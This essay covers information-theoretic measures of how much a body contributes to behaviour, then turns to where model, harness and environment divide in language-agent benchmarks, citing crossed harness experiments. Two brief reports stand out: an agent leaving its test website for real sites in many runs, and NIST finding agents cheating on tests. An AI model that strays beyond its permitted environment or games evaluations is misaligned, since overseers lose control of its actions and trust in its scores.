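Researchers didn't settle on the unique part as their measure. Langer and Ay's *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (2021) cites a later numerical comparison that recommended an older measure, MC_W, which is calculated from the states of the world.

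### The share changes during a hop

*Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) applied MC_W to a more realistic movement. It compared three ways of driving the leg in a simulation of a single mass hopping on one leg. The first model had a realistic muscle, whose force depends in a complicated way on its length and speed. The second had a simplified muscle, whose force changes in proportion to its speed. In both, a reflex set the signal stimulating the muscle based on the muscle's own force 15 milliseconds earlier. The third model had an electric motor that copied the recorded path of the realistic muscle. All three models hopped to the same height.

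The team divided the range of each variable into 300 intervals and calculated MC_W in bits, without rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. The realistic muscle scored 7.219 bits, the simplified muscle 4.975 and the motor 4.960. The motor model traced nearly the same path as the realistic muscle but scored about 30% lower, so the path of a movement doesn't show how much the body contributed.

These models contain no randomness, so the current state always determines the command, and MC_A would be 1 for all of them. MC_W still works because many different states occur with nearly the same command. Without randomness, MC_W is the uncertainty about the next state when only the command is known. A high score for the muscle means that its stimulation signal is relatively little help in predicting where the body will be next. The motor's voltage helps more because the controller calculates it from errors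 in position and speed.

The size of the difference depends on the measure. In earlier work, Haeufle and colleagues estimated that a controller needs about 20 times less information to produce hopping with muscle than with an electric motor. That figure measures what the controller needs, while the 30% result measures what its signal leaves undetermined, so the two don't contradict each other.

The team also calculated MC_W at each moment. While the hopper is in the air, only its motion and gravity matter, so MC_W is the same in all three models and rises and falls with speed. At landing, it drops in every model. For the motor and the simplified muscle, it stays below its peak until the next flight. For the realistic muscle, it falls sharply just after landing, then climbs as the muscle slows the body, reaching its highest value around the middle of ground contact. A single average does not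 show these changes, and including more time in the air would change the average for the same leg.

### What the number depends on

The result also depends on where the researcher measures the action. A command to a muscle begins as nerve stimulation, which changes the muscle's activity and then its force. *Morphological Computation Increases From Lower- to Higher-Level of Biological Motor Control Hierarchy* reports a larger share for the body when the action is measured at a higher level of control, since everything below that level then counts as body. In one of its simulations, a rhythmic signal drives an oscillation for four seconds and then stops. MC_W is low while the signal is on, because the signal contains most of the information about the movement, and high afterwards, when the body swings by itself.

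For continuous movements, the number also depends on the precision of the measurements. Patterson (2026), in *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory*, notes that in a continuous system without randomness, mutual information is finite only if the researcher chooses a probability distribution for the surroundings and a limit on how finely to measure the state. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues found that their results were most stable when they divided the measurements into more than 100 intervals, but they did not determine how many intervals were best.

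A high value doesn't mean the robot performs well. Zahedi and Ay state that their measures don't capture the quality of behavior, and Patterson's results confirm this. Patterson simulated a four-legged robot with six alternative leg mechanisms, trained a controller for each and measured how closely the robot followed a commanded speed over rough ground. Two designs tied for the smallest error, 0.154, but the one with rigid joints had the lowest MC_W of the six, 0.211, and the one with soft springs in its joints had the highest, 0.438.

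Patterson proposes other measures, including how much one can learn about a random push on a robot's legs from its new state, if its earlier states and the current command are already known. This measure tracked performance more closely, falling from 0.133 for the rigid design to 0.044 for the design with the largest error. Patterson describes the experiment as preliminary because training involves chance, so firm conclusions would need many repeated runs.

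Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, doubts that information theory will be much use for designing robots. He argues that information-theoretic measures reduce a continuous interaction, with events on several time scales at once, to a simplified series of separate states. They are also an indirect target at best, since a designer who wants a robot to walk well can measure the walking and train the controller on that. This is a strong objection to using MC_W as a design goal, especially given Patterson's results, but a weaker one to using it to explain a difference between systems, because performance alone would not have distinguished the muscle from the motor that copied it.

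### Does using a body well take a simpler controller?

If a good body reduces the work of control, robots that use their bodies well should have simple controllers. Langer and Ay (2021) found this pattern in simulated agents. They then asked why an agent with a suitable body would need a complex controller. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022), they answer that it needs one to learn.

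Langer and Ay simulated agents whose task is to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls, where they get stuck. Each agent has two sensors that detect only whether a wall is within range, and two wheels that turn fast or slowly. Its controller has two units, each with two possible values. In "complete" agents, each unit receives the previous values of both units, while in "split" agents it receives only its own. Langer and Ay measured the controller's complexity partly by how much information passes between the units. They measured the body's contribution with a version of MC_W that uses sensor readings.

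Some of the agents had to learn to predict their sensor readings after each action. Over 20,000 steps, complete agents of this type avoided being stuck 15.21% of the time on average. Split agents did so 8.01% of the time, barely more than the 7.95% for agents that moved at random.

Other agents received accurate predictions based on a record of their own experience. With these predictions, complete agents avoided being stuck 33.83% of the time and split agents 33.69%. The connection between the units made almost no difference when agents did not have to learn how their surroundings worked.

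Among the complete agents that had to learn predictions, controller complexity in the most successful third rose during roughly the first 400 steps and then fell steeply, while it remained high in the less successful agents. By the end, the successful agents also had more morphological computation, 1.64 compared with 1.5. Langer and Ay compare this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who at first expects riding slowly to be easier and has to discover that speed keeps the bicycle upright.

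An agent may need a more complex controller while learning to use its body than it does afterwards. The comparison of complete and split agents is the best evidence, because the researchers removed the connection themselves instead of only observing that complexity and success varied together. But removing a connection from a controller with only two units is a drastic change that might hurt learning for reasons that wouldn't apply to a larger controller. Even the complete agents were stuck most of the time. Langer and Ay also acknowledge that their task may be too simple to show what a complex controller is good for after learning.

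### Applying the measures to a language agent

To calculate MC_A or MC_W for a language agent, a researcher would need to define the agent's world and actions, record both at every step, and describe the states compactly enough that the same states recur.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, draws a suitable boundary by treating everything that processes or responds to the model's output, including the harness, as part of the environment. Zahedi and Ay similarly count the body as part of the world. In the report, an action is one completed output of the model. As with muscles, reading the action later, for example after the harness has checked and possibly rejected a command, would count some of the harness's work as the controller's.

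The states are harder to describe. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists what an agent's state contains: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored or retrieved material, the available tools, and the surroundings, including files, databases and the time. Such a state will almost never occur twice, so nobody could estimate probabilities by counting. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, suggests a partial solution. Its environments seem unlimited to the agent, but the developer can describe the state using only the contents of a few simulated databases. Even so, ten yes-or-no facts about a database make 1,024 states. With 20 possible commands, that makes 20,480 combinations of state and command, and the agent would have to encounter many of them repeatedly for counting to work.

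The answer would depend largely on which facts are used to describe the world. When a coding agent corrects one line in a project of a thousand files, almost everything stays the same. If the description includes every file, the state before the edit predicts the state after it almost perfectly, and the agent's action seems to contribute almost nothing. If the description includes only whether the tests pass, that one line may account for the entire change.

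Even with a good description, MC_A would be misleading about a competent model. An action can't add more information than the uncertainty that remains about it once the state is known. If a model always issues the correct command in each state, that uncertainty is zero, MC_A is 1, and the model gets no credit. A model that chose at random between a correct and a harmful command would get some credit. *The Token Not Taken* points out that the model, its input, the computing setup and the random numbers used to choose tokens together fully determine each step of an agent. Removing the randomness in token choice would therefore raise MC_A to 1 without any change to the harness.

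Measures of this kind could also find false connections in records of agent runs. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested them on 400 pairs of series generated independently but with a shared trend at the start. A standard significance test found a connection in all 400 pairs. After the researchers removed the early part of the series, the test found one in only 9. Agent runs also have trends, since the conversation grows longer and the work nears completion.

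No published study appears to have calculated MC_A or MC_W for a language model and its harness. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closest. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence future states. Their version is the average conditional mutual information between an action and a later state, given the current state. MC_A subtracts almost the same quantity, but covers only one step. To avoid counting exact states, Song and colleagues convert text into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and train a neural network to estimate the mutual information.

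The estimates of empowerment were close to the correct values in small text-based games, where those values could be calculated. In one game, an agent that had to move around a grid had very low empowerment when immovable boxes enclosed it and higher empowerment when it could push the boxes. The value therefore describes the agent in a particular environment rather than the model alone.

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, empowerment rose with performance in three of the four groups of tasks, but not in shopping. The model Qwen2.5-32B had high empowerment on the tasks set in a copy of Reddit but performed poorly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for real websites. On a set of customer-service tasks where every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls, which produced many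 different error messages. These calls influenced what happened next but didn't help the customer.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied information decomposition to groups of language agents. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To keep the probabilities manageable, Riedl classified each guess as above or below a dividing point. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), neither joint nor shared information alone predicted a group's success, but the combination did. Riedl's study measured how agents depend on one another and didn't separate a model's contribution from its environment's.

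Zahedi and Ay wanted measures they could apply to recordings of animals and robots whose bodies are hard to swap. Evaluators of language agents have less need for such measures because they can change the harness.

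## Deciding what is being tested before running the test

An evaluator who wants to change only an agent's harness must first decide what belongs to the harness. Suppose a coding agent keeps a file of notes about a project. An evaluator who considers the notes part of the agent will copy them to the test machine, while one who considers them part of the environment may start with an empty folder. They can get different scores for what both would call the same agent. Zahedi and Ay had a similar problem with Braitenberg's vehicle, whose wires could count as either controller or body.

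### Model, harness and environment

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a safety benchmark for office agents, write an agent system as

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*),

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness and *E* the task environment. They place permissions, retry rules and memory in *H*, and files, databases and websites in *E*. A tool can therefore straddle the line: the format for calling a database search belongs to *H*, and the database belongs to *E*. The notation has no separate symbol for the effort setting or the token budget, so an evaluator has to specify those as well.

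*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, notes that the boundaries between task, environment and grading program vary from one benchmark to another. It treats the harness as part of the agent, but that choice doesn't settle where the harness ends.

For unclear cases, an evaluator can ask what would disappear if someone replaced the harness with a competitor's. Notes that the harness stores in its own format and inserts into every prompt would probably disappear, so they belong to *H*, while notes in the project folder would remain and belong to *E*. Either way, the evaluator has to specify what the notes contain when the test starts. Empty notes work well for comparing two models, but a test of a product may need the notes that a customer would have after a month of use.

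The same rule applies to skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, such as a company's procedure for refunds. Skills that come with the harness belong to *H*. Skills that a customer writes and would keep after switching belong to *E*.

Some harnesses use a helper model to summarize a long conversation or search through files. Removing the harness would also remove the helper, so the helper belongs to *H*. Its calls still use compute, and *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, counts them toward the budget for each task. In that study the helper is the same model as the main one, so replacing the model also replaces the summarizer. WarpGrep, a product of the company Morph, is instead a separately trained search model that finds relevant code and passes it to the main model. A score obtained with WarpGrep depends on two models, and the evaluator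 should name both.

A person who answers the agent's questions belongs to *E*, because they would still be there if the harness changed. Many tests, including the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, replace this person with another language model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the choice of this second model can considerably affect the score. If a real person helps, their time is part of the cost. METR, which measures AI abilities, recommends including all costs when relating an agent's score to spending. A person who approves risky commands is harder to place, because another product might use an automatic permission rule for the same job, which would belong to *H*.

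### The argument over Otto's notebook

Philosophers have a similar dispute about where a mind ends. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Kirsh and Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

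Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for Inga. He consults it constantly, can access the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information as true when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that belief requires this.

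Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that a connection between two things doesn't make one a part of the other. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

Adams and Aizawa think the answer depends on what happens inside the notebook or the brain. They propose that thinking requires representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention. They also argue that brains process information differently from notebooks and DVD players. But they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

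Their objection works against anyone who argues from connection alone. But Clark and Chalmers also argue from the notebook's role, so the disagreement is partly about how closely that role must match memory's. Clark answered the objection in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) defended the extended mind again in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

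An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides can agree about what would happen if Otto lost his notebook. Someone who wants to know whether Otto can get around the city should test him with it, and a doctor who wants to know how far his disease has progressed should test him without it. The same applies to an agent's notes. Clark and Chalmers think the dispute is about more than terminology, since their view affects how scientists explain behavior, but they accept that in borderline cases the answer may depend on the context in which someone asks.

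Evaluators should choose the boundary before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily choose the one that gives the score they prefer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators begin by determining why they are running a test. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, is written mainly for tests of models, but many of its practices also apply to agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also puts objectives first.

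### Four questions that need different tests

Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI. Which result is useful depends on the purpose of the test. A company that sells the model inside PI needs the 30% score, while a PI user considering a switch to OpenHands needs the 27-point difference.

These percentages don't show how many tasks the model can solve in at least one of the two harnesses. They correspond to about 36 and 19 of the 63 tasks. If each comes from one attempt per task, all of the 19 may be among the 36, or none of them may be.

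| Question | Hold fixed | Vary | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will this product perform? | The whole configuration, as customers receive it | Tasks and users, as in real use, with repeated runs | Pass rate and consistency |
| What is the most this model could do in any surroundings? | The model, the tasks and the grading | Harness, tools, prompts, effort and budget | Best score found, as a minimum |
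| What would replacing one part change? | Every other part | That part | The difference, with the other parts named |
| What does the model carry with it everywhere? | The model and the kind of task | Harness and environment, including unfamiliar ones | What it can do in all of them |

The main difficulty in testing a product's performance is finding tasks that resemble the customer's. Scale AI's benchmark SWE-bench Pro tests how well agents make changes to real software projects. According to Morph, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on its public tasks but only 23.4% on tasks from private company code. The private tasks may be harder, or some of the public code may have been in the model's training data. Either way, a company with private code should not expect an agent to do as well on it as on the public tasks.

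To measure the most a model can do, the evaluator searches for a good configuration, ideally using separate tasks from those that determine the final score. No search can try every harness, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The result also depends on the budget. METR describes the common practice of raising the budget until the score levels off, but on some tasks it may never do so.

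Replacing one part of an agent while holding everything else fixed is difficult when that part is the model, because two models may use different numbers of tokens at different prices. Under the same token limit, one may cost far more, while a shared spending limit can let one do more work. The evaluator has to decide which limit the user will face. The result also applies only when the other parts stay the same, so finding out whether a better model is better in every harness requires a crossed experiment that runs each model in each harness.

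A test might aim to measure the competence a model carries into every environment. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar idea for people, the "Naked Mind", which they describe as "a package of resources and operations we can always bring to bear". A model without a harness would score zero on an agent's tasks, so the closest substitute for testing the model alone seems to be testing it with a harness that does as little as possible, but that can be misleading.

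*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of help on a task of collecting records while faults occur. At the highest level, the harness performs every critical step, and the models tie. At the lowest, the model does everything and differences appear, but the score doesn't show whether a weak model failed because it responded badly to a fault or because it couldn't copy out the finished records. At the middle level, the harness does the copying and the model only decides whether to retry or skip after a fault. This helps explain why the weakest models scored zero at the lowest level.

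Even a minimal harness therefore places its own demands on the model, so it is safer to test the model in several harnesses and see which abilities it shows in all of them. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also recommends checking whether each run reached a valid end, as well as whether the agent succeeded at the task. Success in every harness tested still doesn't guarantee success in another.

### One score, three readings

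People usually publish a score without specifying which of these questions it answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (May 2026), argues that people read the same score in three incompatible ways. Researchers comparing models across papers treat it as a fact about the model, people tracking the field's progress treat it as a fact about the benchmark, and companies deciding what to deploy treat it as a fact about the agent. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined, because the model and the harness produced the score together.

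Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, Scale's standard setup, and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. The six leading models in SEAL at the time ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%, a spread of 4.9 points. Switching the harness therefore changed the score nearly twice as much as switching from Opus 4.5 to the lowest-scoring of the six models would have.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Scale measured the 45.9% itself, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, while Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported. The two tests may have differed in other ways, such as how many turns the agent could take, so the harness may not account for the whole 9.5-point gap.

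The 4.9-point spread also depends on which models were leading. By September 2026, according to Morph, the top six on Scale's leaderboard ranged from 45.9% to 61.5%, a spread of 15.6 points, although the top three ran in a different harness from the rest. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. Such models will have similar scores, which makes the harness look more important by comparison.

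Zhang and colleagues also cite WarpGrep as evidence that models and harnesses interact, reporting that adding it reverses the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. But Morph reports that WarpGrep adds 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model it tested, so if both models have it, the gap between them changes by only about a tenth of a point. The reversal must come almost entirely from giving WarpGrep to one model and not the other, which isn't an interaction. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, which crossed three models with three harnesses, is better evidence on this point.

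The WarpGrep example still supports the case for disclosure, since a reader who didn't know which model had the search helper would draw the wrong conclusion about the models.

### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" covering seven subjects:

- **Execution:** the machine or container, access to files and the network, time limits and maximum number of steps.
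- **Tools:** the available tools, how the harness describes them to the model, and what error messages look like.
- **Context:** the maximum length of the prompt, how the harness shortens or retrieves text, and any lasting memory.
- **Scheduling:** the agent's loop, when it stops or retries, and whether it delegates work.
- **Observability:** what the harness records, and whether someone can investigate a failure afterwards.
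- **Verification:** how the harness checks output, and whether the agent runs tests or reviews its own work.
- **Governance:** permissions, forbidden actions and the points at which a person must approve.

The card describes the harness and part of the environment, so a reader also needs details of the model. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model's version, its effort setting, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards were on. The host can affect scores a great deal. Epoch AI got different scores from the same open models on different hosts, partly because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. A complete record should also cover the borderline items, including the contents of any starting notes, the names of helper models and the instructions for a simulated user.

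Disclosure shows readers that two scores come from different harnesses, but not how much of the gap each difference caused. It also doesn't prevent developers from choosing the harness that most favors their model and describing it accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not solve this problem.

### The case for one standard harness

One alternative is to test every model in the same harness. Epoch AI argues that adjusting the harness for each model makes models hard to compare and risks tuning the harness to the benchmark. It considers a standard harness such as mini-swe-agent usually sufficient for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety uses one harness for its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model in Terminus 2, which provides a command line and no special tools. Scale Labs also used a single harness,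 SWE-Agent, for early SWE-Bench Pro results. After finding cases of cheating in its agent tests, NIST suggested standard rules for each benchmark on what agents may and may not use.

If every model is tested in the same harness, developers can't choose one that flatters their own model. The test also has a clear purpose, which is to measure what changes when one model replaces another in that harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid kind of test, but they object that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others, and that it hides improvements developers could make by changing the harness.

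Epoch AI partly agrees, since it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the limits of current ability. The International Network takes a similar position. It wants every model graded the same way, but it lets the purpose of the test determine how strictly to standardize the prompts, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what that model can do.

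A standard harness doesn't remove the need for disclosure either. Morph points to footnotes on Scale's standardized leaderboard showing that some agents had a 50-turn limit and a cost cap, while others had a 250-turn limit and no cost cap.

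## Swapping the harness while keeping the model

A crossed experiment can test whether a comparison made in one standard harness holds in others. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. In one, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two leading models. In another, it usually changed the results no more than rerunning the same agent did.

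### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness on every task. Two models, three harnesses and 50 tasks make 300 runs. The results show whether a harness helps every model or only some. If each model runs only in its own vendor's harness, a difference between two scores could come from either the model or the harness.

Because the tasks are the same, the evaluator can compare results task by task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, ran the model Inkling on 642 coding tasks in several harnesses, including mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and PI, which adds tools for reading and editing files. The outcome was the same in both on 551 tasks. Inkling solved 64 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 27 only in PI, so the difference in pass rate is (64 − 27)/642, or 5.8 percentage points. If the two harnesses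 were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a thousand experiments. For the model GLM-5.3 the split was 15 to 21, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 41% of the time.

Rerunning an unchanged agent also helps show how much of a difference between harnesses could be chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, then reran many of the same combinations. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same combination. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Many striking results come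 from much smaller samples. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test changed by up to 26.7 points between harnesses, but the test had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the difference was four tasks.

Ideally the budgets would be equal as well, but harnesses don't all offer the same controls. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns, but they couldn't set a turn limit in OpenCode, so only the 15-minute time limit applied there. Li and colleagues, whose study supplied the 57% and 30% scores for Claude Opus 5, left most limits at each harness's defaults. They requested high effort in every harness, although that label can mean different amounts of reasoning in different harnesses. Default settings are sensible for comparing products, because users mostly get the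 defaults, but they are less suitable for finding out which feature of a harness caused a difference.

The evaluator also has to check that each harness works on the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own experiment, OpenCode tried to download a search program the first time it needed one and failed because the test machines were offline, so they installed the program beforehand. Dan and colleagues had to patch some test machines before PI and OpenCode would install. Even then, these two harnesses supplied a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent built part of its solution for the wrong version, which crashed the grader, and the runs were counted as failures.

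### When the order of the models changes

Li and colleagues crossed five models with four harnesses that accept models from any vendor: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness (DSH), PI and openJiuwen. They used 120 tasks of general computer work from TUA-Bench, 99 professional tasks from ALE-CLI and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which made 66 configurations in all. The percentages of Terminal-Bench tasks solved in the four shared harnesses were:

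| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 32 | 31 | 28 | 35 | |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands (36 tasks to 31) but trails it by 30 in PI (19 to 38). Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so a rerun could easily erase Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands. GPT's lead in PI is much harder to attribute to luck. The size of the gap between the two models therefore almost certainly depends on the harness, even if Claude is not the better model in OpenHands.

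No harness is much better than the others overall. The harnesses' averages range only from 28% to 35%, while the models' averages range from 7% to 54%. A harness's influence depends mostly on how well it suits a particular model. Changing the harness reorders the top three models, but Kimi K3 is fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifth in every harness.

A model's best harness often changes from one benchmark to another. GPT-6 Astra did best in openJiuwen on TUA-Bench and in PI on the other two benchmarks. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each did best in a different harness on each of the three benchmarks. Only Kimi K3 had the same best harness on all three, scoring 5.6 to 11.1 points higher in openJiuwen than in its next best harness. Even that advantage depended on the type of task. On ALE-CLI, Kimi scored 24.8 points higher in openJiuwen than in PI on life-science tasks but 2.3 points lower on computing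 and mathematics.

Models did not always do best in their own vendor's harness, even though the vendor can design the two together. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but it trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Codex was never GPT's best harness and trailed the best alternative by 2.2 to 4.8 points. This comparison is a little unfair to the vendors because the highest of four alternative scores is partly due to luck. If all five harnesses were equally good for GPT, Codex would still usually trail the top scorer by a few points.

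*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing a single alternative, mini-swe-agent. Its 53 tasks involve changes to software that serves AI models to users, and each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 159 attempts. In mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 75.5% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 73.6% in Codex, or 3 fewer attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 69.8% in Claude Code, or 9 fewer. The vendors' harnesses gave no advantage here, and the evidence that they reduced performance is weak.

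Vendors' knowledge of their own models may still help with individual features. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents that have to work through large amounts of information. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in a simple harness but only 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework, partly because it delegated work to helper agents without giving them the tools they needed. But when the model could call its tools by writing short programs, it scored 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' version of this feature and 49.3% with Anthropic's.

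### Experiments with small differences

Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 of their tasks, with 50 minutes for each task. They measured these percentages of tasks solved, with the spreads calculated before rounding:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | PI | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
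| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the harness hardly affects the score. Of the six comparisons between harnesses for these two models, only Kimi's 1.7-point difference between PI and OpenCode is statistically significant, and one such result in six is not strong evidence of a real effect. Inkling's low score in PI, however, is a real effect.

Dan and colleagues also scored each of the 5,778 results as 1 for a solved task or 0 for a failure and calculated how much of the variance each factor accounts for. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. They attribute the remaining 65.0% to variation from run to run. Since each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once, this remainder must also include any tendency of a particular model or harness to do well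 on particular tasks.

The share of variance in individual results is a poor guide to practical importance, so a share of 0.29% need not be negligible. In Inkling's runs in PI and OpenCode, the choice of harness changes the failure rate from 15.9% to 8.4%, a reduction of nearly half, yet it accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance. Almost all the variance is between successes and failures within each harness.

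Comparing the shares with one another is more useful. The model's share is about nine times the harness's, or about four times if the harness's share includes the interaction, as it does in *MedicalHarness*. Both ratios depend heavily on Inkling. Averaged over the three harnesses, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by only 0.9 points, so in an experiment with just those two models, the choice of model would matter no more than the choice of harness.

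Liu and Han found a similar pattern with seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hard tasks, each harness was the best for two models, and Claude Code and mini-swe-agent tied on the seventh model. Four of the models also ran on 445 other tasks, and this larger sample gives more precise estimates. Comparing each pair of harnesses on each of the four models gives twelve differences in pass rate, eight of which were within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. Claude Code sends the model the most text at each step and mini-swe-agent the least, but on average their pass rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

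Their experiment also has exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its OpenCode runs, but only 21 and 20 in its mini-swe-agent runs, a difference of 14 points on average. OpenCode would therefore look like a poor harness to someone who had tested only Qwen, and an excellent one to someone who had tested only DeepSeek on hard tasks.

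The result also holds outside programming. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. They tested two models in each of three harnesses and ran each combination three times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Scores are the weighted percentage of grading criteria that the work meets, with about 150 criteria per task. This grading method probably makes harnesses look more alike, because a harness fault that spoils one part of the work lowers the score by a few points, whereas on a coding benchmark it might make the whole task fail.

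### The effect on cost

Differences in time and cost are often larger than differences in score. In the banking tasks, GPT-5.2 took 1,771 seconds per task in OpenHands and 977 in OpenCode, but scored slightly lower in OpenHands. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DSH at $19.94. PI made 2,560 calls to the model, and DSH made 11,879.

Vats and Golev found the most dramatic difference between harnesses, which was in token use. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and with only 50 tasks, most of the differences could be due to chance. But OpenCode used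 about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task (1,147,740 compared with 28,142 with Qwen).

The factor of 40 is doubtful. Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks, so its figure implies about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or roughly 750 for each of its 18 turns. The instructions that a harness normally resends every turn are probably longer than that alone. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reported, but for the other two harnesses they added up input, output and cached tokens. Cached tokens are repeated text that the provider has stored and usually bills at a lower rate, and Goose's total probably omits most of them. The two harnesses they counted the same way, OpenCode and OpenHands, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

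*Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that software for recording token use can count cached tokens twice for some harnesses but not for others, so it checks its cost figures against what the providers actually billed.

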